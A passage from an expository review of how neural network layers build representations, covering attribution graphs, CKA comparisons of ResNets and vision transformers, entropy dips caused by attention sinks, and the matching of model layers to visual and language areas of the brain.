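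Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The graphs also contain nodes that nobody can interpret, which stand for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce. The method takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to "Dallas".

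These graphs can also make a computation look shallower than it is, because a feature in this kind of replacement can add to many later layers at once. If the original model computes B from A and then C from B, the replacement may learn to produce both B and C from A, and the graph would then show one step where the model takes two.

### The layers where each step happens

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, examined the Dallas question layer by layer in Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model with 34 layers. They used Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a vector makes more likely at any later point. At the word "Dallas", "Texas" was among the lens's top five words from layer 6. At the end of the prompt, "Texas" entered the top five only at layer 23, and "Austin" followed at layer 26.

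To find out where the model uses this information, they replaced the vector at "Dallas" with the one from the same question about Oakland. This changed the answer at layer 24 or earlier, but not from layer 25 on. The pattern was reversed at the last token, so attention apparently moves the relevant information to the end of the prompt around layer 25.

Next they swapped only the part of the vector that represents the state. The swap produced the new state's capital in 92 per cent of 40 pairs when made at the city's name in layer 21, but in at most 8 per cent when made at the last token. On the Dallas question, the swap made the model answer "California".

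Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model works out the capital from the state stored at the city's name and doesn't use the copy at the last token. The first claim is better supported than the second. They also found that, near the output, the lens's direction for a word becomes similar to the direction that makes the model produce that word. Adding the California direction at the last token may therefore have just made the model produce "California", whether or not it normally uses the state stored there.

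In 77 per cent of questions about other countries, the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country did, which Zahedi and colleagues see as a sign of a memorised shortcut. But swapping the country at the city's name still gave the new country's capital in 98 per cent of pairs. If the model had only a shortcut from city to capital, this swap shouldn't have worked. The order in which words become readable at one position is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can use an intermediate step. However, the swaps inserted the new state or country at four times the strength of the old one, so they may reveal a route that the model can take but doesn't normally need.

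### Comparing the chains

| Chain | Network | Steps | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines and simple curves to curves | InceptionV1 | 1 | Two neighbouring layers |
| Parts of a head to a dog's head facing either way | InceptionV1 | 3 | Four successive layers |
| "Po" + "or" to "poor" | Llama 2 7B | 2 | Mostly layers 1 and 2 of 32 |
| Dallas to Texas to Austin | Gemma-3-4B-it | 2 | "Texas" readable from layer 6, "Austin" from layer 26, of 34 |

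All of these chains are short. In InceptionV1, each chain has as many steps as the layers it crosses, because each layer receives only the previous layer's output. If a layer uses a feature from several layers earlier, every layer in between has to pass it on. The dog units may do this for the car feature after layer 4c.

In a transformer, the residual stream can carry information forward to later layers without any further computation. "Texas" is readable at layer 6, and the model can still use it more than fifteen layers later. The Dallas chain therefore covers about 60 per cent of Gemma's layers but has only two known steps. This is consistent with the finding that late layers in Llama 3.1 70B depend only weakly on one another.

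A language model can also take more steps than its layers allow by writing out intermediate results, since each new token gets its own pass through the network. An image classifier such as InceptionV1 has only one pass. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma to reason step by step and checked whether a lens ranked the correct answer first before the model had written any reasoning. For questions that require two facts, it did so in about 40 per cent of the cases the model got right. For puzzles about arranging several objects in order, the figure was only 5 to 7 per cent, lower than for a plausible wrong answer. The model seems to solve these puzzles only as it writes.

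In both kinds of network, a single layer can contain several types of feature. Layer 4c of InceptionV1, for example, has units for wheels as well as the unit for whole cars. In language models, the mixture also depends on the token. Llama 2 7B has mostly joined the pieces of a two-piece word by layer 2, but a six-piece word takes until layer 6. In layer 25 of Gemma, the lens's top word is still "Dallas" at the city's name but already "Texas" at the end of the same prompt.

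## Comparing layers across architectures and training objectives

A CNN that labels photographs differs from a language model in architecture, training objective and data, so a difference between their layers could come from any of the three. Vision transformers help separate these causes. They have nearly the same architecture as language models but take in images, and researchers have trained them for several tasks. Comparing such models requires measures that cover a whole layer, because a unit in one network has no counterpart in another.

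### How similar two layers are

One such measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers run the same images through both networks and make a table for each layer, with a row and a column for every image. Each entry is the dot product of two images' activations, which is large when the same units respond strongly to both images. They then centre each table so that every row and column averages zero. If K′ and L′ are the centred tables, the score is

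CKA = Σ K′ᵢⱼL′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K′ᵢⱼ² × Σ L′ᵢⱼ²)

It is 1 if the tables are the same apart from their scale, and 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose layers A and B have one unit each, and the images show a beagle, a poodle and a bus. The unit in A responds with 1, 1 and −2, and the unit in B with 2, 0 and −2. Both layers separate the dogs from the bus, but only B separates the beagle from the poodle. To compare the layers, we make a 3 × 3 table for each one by multiplying its responses to every pair of images, including each image paired with itself. Multiplying the matching entries of the two tables and adding the results gives 36. The squared entries add up to 36 for A and 64 for B. CKA is the first sum divided by the square root of the product of the other two, which is 36/√(36 × 64) = 36/48, or 0.75.

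Centered kernel alignment (CKA) represents each layer as a table of dot products between its activations for every pair of inputs. These tables are the same size however many units a layer has, so CKA can compare layers of different widths. Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the score. However, the score doesn't show which features two layers share, and a few large activations can dominate it because they contribute most to the dot products.

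### ResNets and vision transformers

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner et al., 2021) computed CKA for every pair of layers in several ResNets and ViTs. In the ResNets, early layers resembled each other and late layers resembled each other, but the two groups were much less similar. The ViTs were more uniform, with considerable similarity even between early and late layers.

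Residual connections explain much of the similarity between early and late layers in ViTs. In ViTs, the vector that skips a layer is much longer, relative to what the layer adds, than in a ResNet. Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs with no residual connections in one block. The layers before that block had little similarity to the layers after it, and performance fell by 4 per cent when the block was in the middle of the network.

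Layers can do different things even when their CKA pattern is uniform, as it is in ViTs. Units in ViTs respond to colours in early layers and objects in later ones, and DINOv2 stops working when a layer from one part of the network replaces a layer from another.

The two architectures also reach similar states at different depths. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The remaining ViT layers didn't closely match any part of the ResNet. Raghu and colleagues think this is because those layers mainly update the separate vector that the ViT uses to predict the label. Relative depth worked well for matching layers between two Qwen language models of different sizes, but it evidently works poorly when the architectures differ.

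ViTs may need fewer early layers because attention can combine distant patches even in the first layer. Raghu and colleagues measured the average distance over which each attention head draws information. In the lowest layers, some heads drew mostly on nearby patches and others on the whole image, while in the highest layers every head was global. The researchers then compared subsets of heads from the first block with early ResNet layers. The more local the heads were, the more similar they were to the ResNet layers.

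A ViT has to learn this local processing, which a CNN has by design. Large ViTs trained only on ImageNet didn't learn it in their early layers and performed much worse than ones first trained on JFT-300M, Google's collection of about 300 million images. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) reports that ViTs trained on little data also needed more layers to reach states similar to a ResNet's. So the depth at which the two architectures match depends partly on the training data.

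The amount of training data affected higher layers more than lower ones. Raghu and colleagues compared ViTs trained on parts of JFT-300M with one trained on all of it. With 3 per cent of the images, the lower layers were already very similar to those of the model trained on the full dataset, but the higher layers needed far more data to reach that similarity.

### Where the answer comes from

Raghu and colleagues also ran a small, well-controlled test of the objective. They trained a ViT to predict the label from the average of its patch vectors instead of the usual separate vector. They changed nothing else except the initial learning rate.

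In the standard ViT, a patch vector in the last block still resembled the part of the picture it came from, and probes could not predict the label well from a single patch vector. In the averaging version, the patch vectors kept less information about location, and a single one predicted the label about as well as all of them. The architecture was almost identical and both versions learned to label images, so the late layers differed because the model used their vectors differently. This is direct evidence that late layers adapt to the output, but it compares two ways of producing a label, and a language model doesn't produce labels.

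### The best layer for other tasks

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared models with more varied objectives. They first took vectors from every layer of several language models and tested them on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts, grouping similar ones and judging how close two sentences are in meaning. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle.

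The best layer's score can't be lower than the last layer's, so some of the smaller gains may come from picking the best layer after seeing the results. That is unlikely to explain gains of 16 per cent, or why the best layers were so often near the middle.

To describe the layers themselves, Skean and colleagues used matrix entropy. For the token vectors of one text, it measures whether their total squared length is spread over many directions or concentrated in a few. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on give the amount along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and the entropy is

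S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The researchers mostly measured the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalue shares, which is a special case of a more general formula. Take a text of two tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their Gram matrix has two eigenvalues of 1, so each has a 0.5 share of the total, and the entropy is 0.69. If the first vector becomes (3, 0), the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33, even though the vectors still point in the same two directions.

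Entropy dipped sharply in Pythia's middle layers but stayed high throughout BERT, which isn't autoregressive. Skean and colleagues suggest that BERT doesn't need to discard as much information because it has access to the whole text at once. They describe the curves of Mamba, an autoregressive language model that isn't a transformer, as flatter than Pythia's, although one of their captions groups the two as showing pronounced changes. If the flatter description is right, autoregressive training alone isn't enough to produce a deep dip.

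The same paper also compares Llama 3 8B with versions that other researchers had modified to attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, then trained further to produce good text vectors. One version, trained without labelled examples, had higher entropy than the original, while another that also had supervised training had lower entropy. Attending to the whole text therefore doesn't always keep entropy high.

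### Image models that predict the next piece

If late layers return to the format of the output, the last layers of a model that predicts pieces of images should be less useful for recognising objects than earlier layers. AIM, which Alaaeldin El-Nouby and colleagues introduced in 2024, can be used to test this because it predicts each patch of an image from earlier patches. Skean and colleagues used probes to predict ImageNet labels from every layer of AIM and four other image transformers: a ViT trained on labels, DINOv2, MAE, and BEiT, which fills in missing patches.

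Accuracy rose through the last layer in those four models. In AIM, accuracy peaked at intermediate layers and entropy dipped there, much as in Pythia. Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training matters more than whether a model works with text or images.

However, AIM is only one model, and the five models were not trained on the same images with only the objective changed. The result for the label-trained ViT is unsurprising, since the probes tested almost exactly what it had learned to do.

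BERT fits the conclusion only partly. It lacks the dip in entropy, as expected, but its intermediate layers still outperform its last layer on the text tasks. BEiT has a similar objective for images, yet its last layer was the best. The difference could come from the data, the tests, or how closely each model's last layer has to match its output. Whether a model is autoregressive therefore doesn't fully predict which layer will be best.

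Image GPT, an older model, provides a second autoregressive case. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2020 as a transformer that generates pictures by predicting one pixel after another. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compared it with DINOv2, CLIP and the CNN VGG-19, using 5,640 photographs of textures in 47 categories, three artificial versions of each texture with different amounts of structure, and the same number of photographs of objects.

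To compare layers, they checked whether images that are close neighbours in one layer are also close neighbours in another, much as Acevedo and colleagues did with sentences. For photographs of objects, layers in VGG-19, CLIP and DINOv2 became less alike the further apart they were. In Image GPT, the early and late layers both differed most from the middle ones. We would expect this if the model moves away from pixels and then back towards them.

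Probes gave similar results. De Paolis and colleagues trained probes on an early, a middle and a late layer of each model to recognise the texture categories. Accuracy was highest at the middle layer for Image GPT and at the late layer for the other three models. Three layers are too few to locate a peak precisely, but the pattern agrees with the AIM results.

The table lists where the vectors were most useful for each model. The tests differ, so the scores themselves aren't comparable.

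| Model | Training task | Best layer | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Predict the next token | Intermediate, often near the middle | 32 text tasks |
| BERT | Fill in missing words | Intermediate | 32 text tasks |
| ViT | Label images | Last | ImageNet labels |
| DINOv2 | Match views of the same image | Last | ImageNet labels |
| BEiT and MAE | Fill in missing patches | Last | ImageNet labels |
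| AIM | Predict the next patch | Intermediate | ImageNet labels |
| Image GPT | Predict the next pixel | Middle of three tested | Texture categories |

The two models come from different groups, and one predicts patches while the other predicts pixels, so their agreement is less likely to be a coincidence. They support the idea that late layers become less useful for recognition as they return towards the output format. They are weaker evidence that the data doesn't matter, because Image GPT was also by far the largest of the four models in the texture study, with 49 layers examined compared with 12 to 24 in the others. The paper states that all four were trained on ImageNet, but DINOv2 was trained on a different collection of 142 million images.

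As the textures in the images became simpler, Image GPT's middle layers differed less from its other layers. For the simplest black-and-white patterns, the information changed once near the input and stayed much the same through the remaining layers. CLIP and DINOv2 also changed less across their layers when the textures were simple. A model's layers may therefore show a clear progression only when the input has enough content.

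Architecture seemed to matter more for which pictures a model treated as similar. Image GPT, CLIP and DINOv2 largely agreed with each other on every type of texture, while VGG-19 agreed with them mainly on real photographs. The three transformers also matched the judgements of 51 people more closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.66 for VGG-19. But each correlation is based on only six pairs of texture types, and VGG-19 was the only CNN. Image GPT grouped textures like the other transformers, but the depth at which its vectors were most useful was closer to that of autoregressive language models.

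### Why entropy falls

Skean and colleagues interpret the dip in entropy as a sign that middle layers filter out unneeded information. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the dip to a simpler cause, which is a single token whose vector has an extremely large norm.

Many language models place a special marker at the start of every text. In six models from five families, the length of this marker's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers. Researchers call such values massive activations. Entropy fell at the same depth, and many attention heads began to put much of their weight on the marker, which is then called an attention sink. The marker contributes very little to the weighted average, so these heads add almost nothing to the other positions.

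Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that such a token must lower the entropy. Let M be the squared length of its vector, R the total squared length of all the others, and c = M/R. The largest eigenvalue then has a share of at least

p₁ ≥ c / (c + 1)

If c is 99, at least 99 per cent of the total lies along one direction. For a text of 100 tokens, the entropy is then at most about 0.10, however the other 99 vectors are arranged. The maximum is 4.61, when all directions have equal shares.

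In a direct test of the cause in Llama 3 8B, removing what the first MLP adds to the marker kept the marker's vector close in length to the others. The attention sinks disappeared, and entropy stayed at about 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Some other models needed the same change at several layers.

This makes a dip in entropy poor evidence that a model is discarding details of the text. The marker's vector is nearly the same whatever the text is, and it can lower the entropy even if the vectors for the words lose no information. AIM's dip might have a similar cause, since other ViTs also have a few extremely large activations. De Paolis and colleagues clipped such large activations in the transformers they studied to keep them from distorting the comparison.

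### Low entropy and high dimension

Another measure, intrinsic dimension, seems to give the opposite result for the same part of the network. It is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point within a set, however many numbers each point's vector contains. For example, a position along a curved road needs one coordinate, even though the road runs through three-dimensional space.

Researchers can estimate the intrinsic dimension of a set of vectors from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. In d dimensions, doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2ᵈ. If a point has 10 neighbours within a distance of 1 and 80 within a distance of 2, the eightfold increase suggests three dimensions. Emily Cheng and colleagues reported in 2024 that the intrinsic dimension of language models' vectors rises to a peak in the intermediate layers. This rise suggests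 expansion, which seems to conflict with the compression suggested by low entropy.

Intrinsic dimension and entropy can rank two shapes in opposite orders. Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle specifies each point. Their two eigenvalues are equal, so the entropy is 0.69. Points that fill a rectangle 100 units long and 1 unit wide have an intrinsic dimension of 2, but their eigenvalues are in the ratio 10,000 to 1, so the entropy is only about 0.001. The rankings differ because entropy gives more weight to directions in which the points are more spread out, while intrinsic dimension depends only on how many coordinates are needed to specify a point.

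The two measures also tend to cover different sets of vectors. Entropy in these studies is calculated from the tokens within one text, including the marker at the start, while intrinsic dimension is calculated from vectors from many texts, commonly one from each. A middle layer can therefore have one enormous vector in every text, which lowers the entropy, while its vectors still vary in many ways from text to text. Dimension can rise as entropy falls, and neither change establishes how abstract the vectors are.

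### Mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used the massive activations to divide language models into three stages. In the mixing stage, which covers roughly the first 20 per cent of the layers but only one layer in some models, heads spread their attention widely over the text. In the compression stage, from about 20 to 85 per cent, the marker dominates, and most heads move little information between tokens. In the refinement stage, the last 15 per cent, the other vectors have grown enough that the marker is less than ten times their length, and many heads focus on a specific position, such as the previous token.

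As in Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last boundary is close to the start of Lad and colleagues' final stage, but there is no boundary halfway. However, when Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions, accuracy in the larger models stayed flat until about 40 to 60 per cent of the way through and then rose sharply. They didn't count this as a new stage because the massive activations didn't change clearly at that point. The number of stages therefore depends partly on the measurement used to define them.

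When the researchers trained a linear probe on each layer of the same models to answer the questions, probe accuracy peaked between 25 and 75 per cent of the way through the layers and then declined, while the logit lens kept improving towards the end. A probe doesn't need the answer to be in the output format, so information about the answer can be easiest to read before the model has converted it into a token.

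Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that compression makes such information easier to read by concentrating it in fewer directions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* finds no consistent compression in the looped models it covers, but probe accuracy at different points in the loop still follows the pattern seen in ordinary models. The middle layers may therefore be useful for another reason, such as being far enough from both the input and the output formats. To test the compression explanation, researchers could remove the massive activations from an ordinary model and check whether the middle layers lose their advantage.

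### What the input already contains

Differences in data can affect the early layers even when the architecture is similar. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) compared vision transformers with language models by giving the vision models photographs and the language models the captions. The main vision models were versions of DINOv2, and the language models included BLOOM and OpenLLaMA. None of these models had learned to match images with text.

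Using 1,000 photographs, He and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict the activations in a layer of one model from those in a layer of the other. They scored it by the correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out examples. Unlike CKA, this method gives a separate score for each direction of prediction.

Prediction generally worked best between middle and late layers. Early language layers could already predict late vision layers fairly well, but early vision layers predicted every language layer poorly. He et al. conclude that language models' representations move away from the surface form of the input sooner, while vision models need more layers to reach a comparable level of meaning.

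Part of the explanation is that the person who wrote a caption has already identified what is in the picture. A language model given the caption "a dog on a sofa" receives the names of two objects, whereas a vision model has to work out from pixels that there is a dog. In this respect, a language model's input is close to an image classifier's output.

Experiments with altered captions support this explanation. When He and colleagues reduced the captions to their nouns or scrambled the word order, the language vectors still predicted the vision vectors about as well as before. The match seems to depend mostly on which words are present, and a language model has that information from its first layer. When the vision vectors were used to predict the language vectors, scrambling reduced the match most. The results for altered photographs were also consistent with the explanation. Turning the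 photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees didn't reduce the match, but removing the background did, and removing the objects reduced it further.

Such a match can be quite coarse. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work which found that image and text models agree less about which examples are neighbours when the test set is larger, and that much of their agreement reflects broad overlap in meaning. With 1,000 everyday photographs, distinguishing broad categories, such as kitchens and dogs, may be enough to produce much of the agreement. The results therefore support the idea that text gives language models a head start in naming things, but they don't show that early language layers represent a scene in as much detail as late vision layers do.

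Gjølbye and colleagues printed 1,481 words and names on photographs and compared the vectors in the last layer of several vision transformers. In DINOv3-H, a large model trained only on images, the capital was among the ten nearest words for 60 per cent of countries. A synonym was among the ten nearest in only 6 per cent of cases, compared with 61 per cent for a word that differed by one letter, such as "touch" for "torch". A language model receives a common word like "torch" as a single token, so it never has to distinguish it from "touch" by its letters. DINOv3-H has to recognise the letters first, and its last layer still groups words by spelling more reliably than by shared meaning.

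## Matching layers to stages in the brain

In people and monkeys, signals from the eyes reach an area at the back of the brain called V1, then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). This route, called the ventral stream, supports object recognition. V1 neurons have small receptive fields and respond to edges, while IT neurons have large receptive fields and many respond to a kind of object whatever its size or position. Researchers can use this sequence as an outside standard to compare a network's layers against. The standard isn't wholly independent of CNNs, because their design loosely imitated the visual cortex, but nobody programmed their later layers to respond as V4 or IT does.

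### Regression and similarity matrices

Both common methods start by showing the same pictures, or playing the same story, to a brain and a model. The first is regression. Researchers fit a linear probe on some of the pictures, with the response at one place in the brain instead of a human label, and then correlate predicted and recorded responses on the rest. A layer may have 130,000 activations when there are fewer than 2,000 pictures, so many sets of weights would fit the training pictures perfectly. Ridge regression deals with this by penalising large weights, choosing those that minimise

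Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

where y is a recorded response, ŷ is the prediction, wᵢ is the weight for activation i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 recent brain-scanning studies of language models and found that 22 used regression of some kind.

The other method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), resembles CKA. Researchers measure how differently a brain area responds to the two pictures in each pair, do the same for a layer, and correlate the two lists of differences. Suppose the pictures show a brown beagle, a white poodle and a white bus, and a brain area's responses differ by 1 for the two dogs, 4 for the beagle and the bus, and 5 for the poodle and the bus. A layer with differences of 2, 8 and 10 has a correlation of 1 with that area. A layer that responds mostly to colour might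 have differences of 5, 4 and 1, for a correlation of −0.85.

Regression can put all the weight on a few useful units, whereas RSA usually weights every unit equally. A layer can therefore score well on regression and badly on RSA.

Researchers repeat the comparison for every layer and assign each brain area the layer with the best score. The assignment doesn't show how much better that layer scored than the others. An area with scores of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.30 for layers 1, 2 and 3 is assigned layer 2, and so is an area with scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.10.

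### CNN layers and the ventral stream

Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques (*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, 2014). The monkeys saw 5,760 images of objects in varied positions and sizes against unrelated backgrounds. The researchers had selected a four-layer CNN for its ability to recognise objects, and used the recordings only to fit the final regression weights.

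Each successive layer predicted IT better than the one before. The top layer explained 48.5 per cent of the variance in a typical IT site, after correction for noise. For V4, the third layer was best, at 51.7 per cent. The CNN also predicted IT significantly better than a hypothetical model given every picture's category, which suggests that the top layer doesn't match IT only because both sort pictures into categories. The hypothetical model explained almost nothing in V4.

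Güçlü and van Gerven found a similar order in the human brain in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2014; journal version 2015). They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. One person had looked at 1,870 greyscale photographs, and the researchers used 1,750 of them to fit the regressions. They assigned each voxel to one of a CNN's eight layers. The average assigned layer was 1.8 in V1, 2.3 in V2, 3.0 in V4 and 4.9 in the lateral occipital complex, a later area that responds to objects.

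Only 13 per cent of the 25,915 voxels passed the test for better-than-chance prediction, and the fit was much weaker for voxels assigned to late layers. The researchers also estimated the complexity of what each group of voxels responds to, using the compressed file size of images projected back from the CNN. Complexity and filter width both rose with the assigned layer, so these results can't separate complexity from span.

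Later work has repeated the basic finding. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* (2023) reports that the first half of a CNN's layers fitted macaque V4 better than the second half, while the second half fitted IT better. *STSBench* (2026) treats the correspondence as established for the ventral stream, and notes that researchers have done much less work with natural images on the dorsal stream, a separate route that handles motion.

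### The effect of training

The order in which CNN layers match stages in the brain depends on what the network has learned as well as on its architecture. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) compared networks with the same architecture trained on many different tasks. For most tasks, V4 matched a higher layer than V1. But V1 and V4 matched the same layer in the untrained network and in networks trained to find edges, locate vanishing points or solve jigsaws. Receptive fields widen with depth in any CNN, trained or not, so this widening is not enough to produce the order.

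Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, tested a specific property instead of looking for the best layer. Earlier recordings from macaques had shown that V2 neurons respond more to textures than to noise with the same mix of fine and coarse detail, while V1 neurons don't. The measure was

M = (texture response − noise response) / (texture response + noise response)

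A neuron that responds at a strength of 12 to a texture and 8 to the noise scores (12 − 8)/(12 + 8), or 0.2. The average score was about 0.00 in V1 and 0.12 in V2. In a trained version of AlexNet, it was −0.04 in the first layer and 0.18 in the second. With random weights, the averages were −0.02 and 0.01. This is good evidence that training creates a step from edges to textures like the one between V1 and V2. The match isn't exact, since the textures that affected the network most were not the ones that affected V2 most.

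However, more than one way of computing the responses can produce a good fit. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that several CNN architectures predicted responses in human visual areas equally well after training and fitting. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict fMRI responses in V1 to V4 without an object recognition task. Such networks can learn representations that don't form a hierarchy. The brain may still process images in a hierarchy, but researchers can't infer that from accurate predictions alone.

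### Vision and language models on the same scenes

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, compared vision and language models with brain activity from the same eight people. The participants had viewed thousands of photographs of natural scenes in a high-resolution fMRI scanner and reported any they had seen before. The researchers divided the cortex into 180 regions in each hemisphere and used RSA to compare each region with every layer of 37 transformers. The vision models received the photographs, and the language models received captions of them.

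For the vision models, V1 and its neighbours matched the shallowest layers best, while regions on the side of the brain that respond to bodies, movement and social scenes matched the deepest. The best-matching layer became deeper from the back of the cortex to the front. As with the unit labels in ViTs, this order didn't depend on a gradually widening receptive field. In regions on the underside of the brain that respond to the layout of a scene, the match was spread over many layers, so a single best layer means less there.

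Language models matched mainly the regions on the side, where they did better than the vision models. In early visual areas their scores were near zero or negative, as with the colour-sensitive layer in the invented example. The language models also showed no progression through the brain's stages with depth. The match was already present in the first layer, rose in later layers and then levelled off. Models that matched better in the first layer also matched better on the plateau (correlation 0.97).

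Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla point out that captions already describe the scene, which gives language models the same head start as in the comparison by He and colleagues. A language model's input contains no edges, so the model has no stage comparable to V1. The missing gradient in this experiment is therefore weak evidence about how language models process language. Researchers need recordings of people listening or reading to study that.

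### Layers and the timing of responses to words

Researchers agree less about the order of language areas than about the order of V1, V2 and V4. Some have still found that deeper layers match higher areas. In a 2024 study by Kumar and colleagues, for example, intermediate layers of BERT best predicted activity in the primary auditory cortex, while deeper layers best predicted activity in parts of the temporal and frontal lobes.

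In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) instead compared layers with the order of events inside each brain area. Nine people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons, listened to a 30-minute podcast. These electrodes can track changes over fractions of a second, which are too fast for fMRI to follow.

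For each word, the researchers took a vector from each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and used it to predict the signal at each electrode, every 25 milliseconds from two seconds before the word began to two seconds after. They found when each layer predicted the signal best and correlated that peak time with the layer's number, separately for words that the model had ranked first and words outside its top five. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the peaks came in exactly the order of the layers.

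| Area | Electrodes | Words the model predicted | Words it didn't predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the early auditory cortex | 28 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

In the temporal pole, the first layer predicted best about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last layer about 400 milliseconds after. Results with Llama 2 were similar. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so the 48 layers aren't independent evidence. But the effect also appeared in a statistical model that allowed for differences between electrodes and patients.

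The order may have a simpler explanation. Goldstein and colleagues took each word's vector from the position of the preceding word, so that the model's input never included a word the listener hadn't yet heard. At that position, an early layer mostly represents the preceding word, while the last layer represents a prediction of the current one. Early layers might match earlier brain activity simply because people hear the preceding word first.

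The researchers tested this by replacing the middle layers with straight-line blends of the first and last. The real layers gave a significantly stronger correlation, which rules out a simple blend, but a model could still shift from one word to the next along a more complicated path. Words the model didn't predict help test this possibility, because the last layer then usually favours a word that the listener doesn't hear. For these words, the order disappeared in the anterior superior temporal gyrus, as this explanation would suggest, but was just as strong in the inferior frontal gyrus. A shift between words therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole effect.

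Goldstein and colleagues also tried four sets of features based on traditional linguistics, for sounds, word parts, syntax and meaning, and found no significant order in time. That comparison is uneven because, with only four levels, even a correlation of 0.85 wouldn't be statistically significant.

### Three languages without a common order

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, looked for an ordering of model layers across the brain. They used fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers, each listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in their own language for more than an hour and a half. They divided the brain into 416 regions and predicted the activity in each from the 12 layers of a multilingual BERT. They fitted the regression on eight of the recording's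 nine sections and tested it on the ninth.

The model predicted activity in many of the same regions in all three languages. But most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in most regions, and the best layers formed no consistent order. Early layers did best in part of the temporal lobe for Mandarin, in frontal regions for English and in occipital regions for French. GPT-2 gave a similar result in English. Mistral, a larger autoregressive model, had clearer differences between layers in some regions but no simple progression from lower to higher areas.

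To check whether the best layers were stable, Yang and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the same participants. In 88.5 to 92.1 per cent of regions, depending on the language, the layer that was best most often was the original best layer. These figures could overstate the stability, because one of 12 layers could be best most often while being best in only a fifth of the samples. The strength of a region's preference for its best layer also had almost no correlation between languages (0.001 to 0.022).

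The scores were very low. Averaged over large networks of regions, the highest correlation between predicted and recorded activity was 0.038, which corresponds to about 0.14 per cent of the variance. Recordings of single listeners are noisy, so a low score doesn't mean the model is irrelevant, but it does make small differences between layers hard to detect. The model also received only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, which gives little context to layers that combine information over long passages. The study is good evidence against a large, consistent gradient under these conditions, but weaker evidence against a subtle one.

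Another result suggests why many layers predict about equally well. FastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context, scored at least as well overall as the multilingual BERT. BERT's last layer added information beyond its own input vectors in only 46 of the 416 regions. If the predictions depend mostly on which word the listener is hearing, all layers that retain this information should predict about equally well. Yang and colleagues also draw this conclusion, and distinguish between predicting the brain's activity and computing the way the brain does.

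The results of the two studies are compatible, because Goldstein and colleagues found an order in time within single areas, and a scanner that takes one image every two seconds would miss a sequence lasting half a second. They suggest that the same neurons in a language area may do over time something like what a transformer does over successive layers. If so, there would be no reason to expect each layer to match a different place, as successive layers do in the visual cortex.

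Spoken language has a milder form of the input problem that captions have. A listener must work out the words from sound, while a language model receives them as tokens. This may be why the area nearest the early auditory cortex showed no order in time. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that this area responds to speech sounds rather than words, and neither GPT-2 XL nor Llama 2 has layers that process sound.
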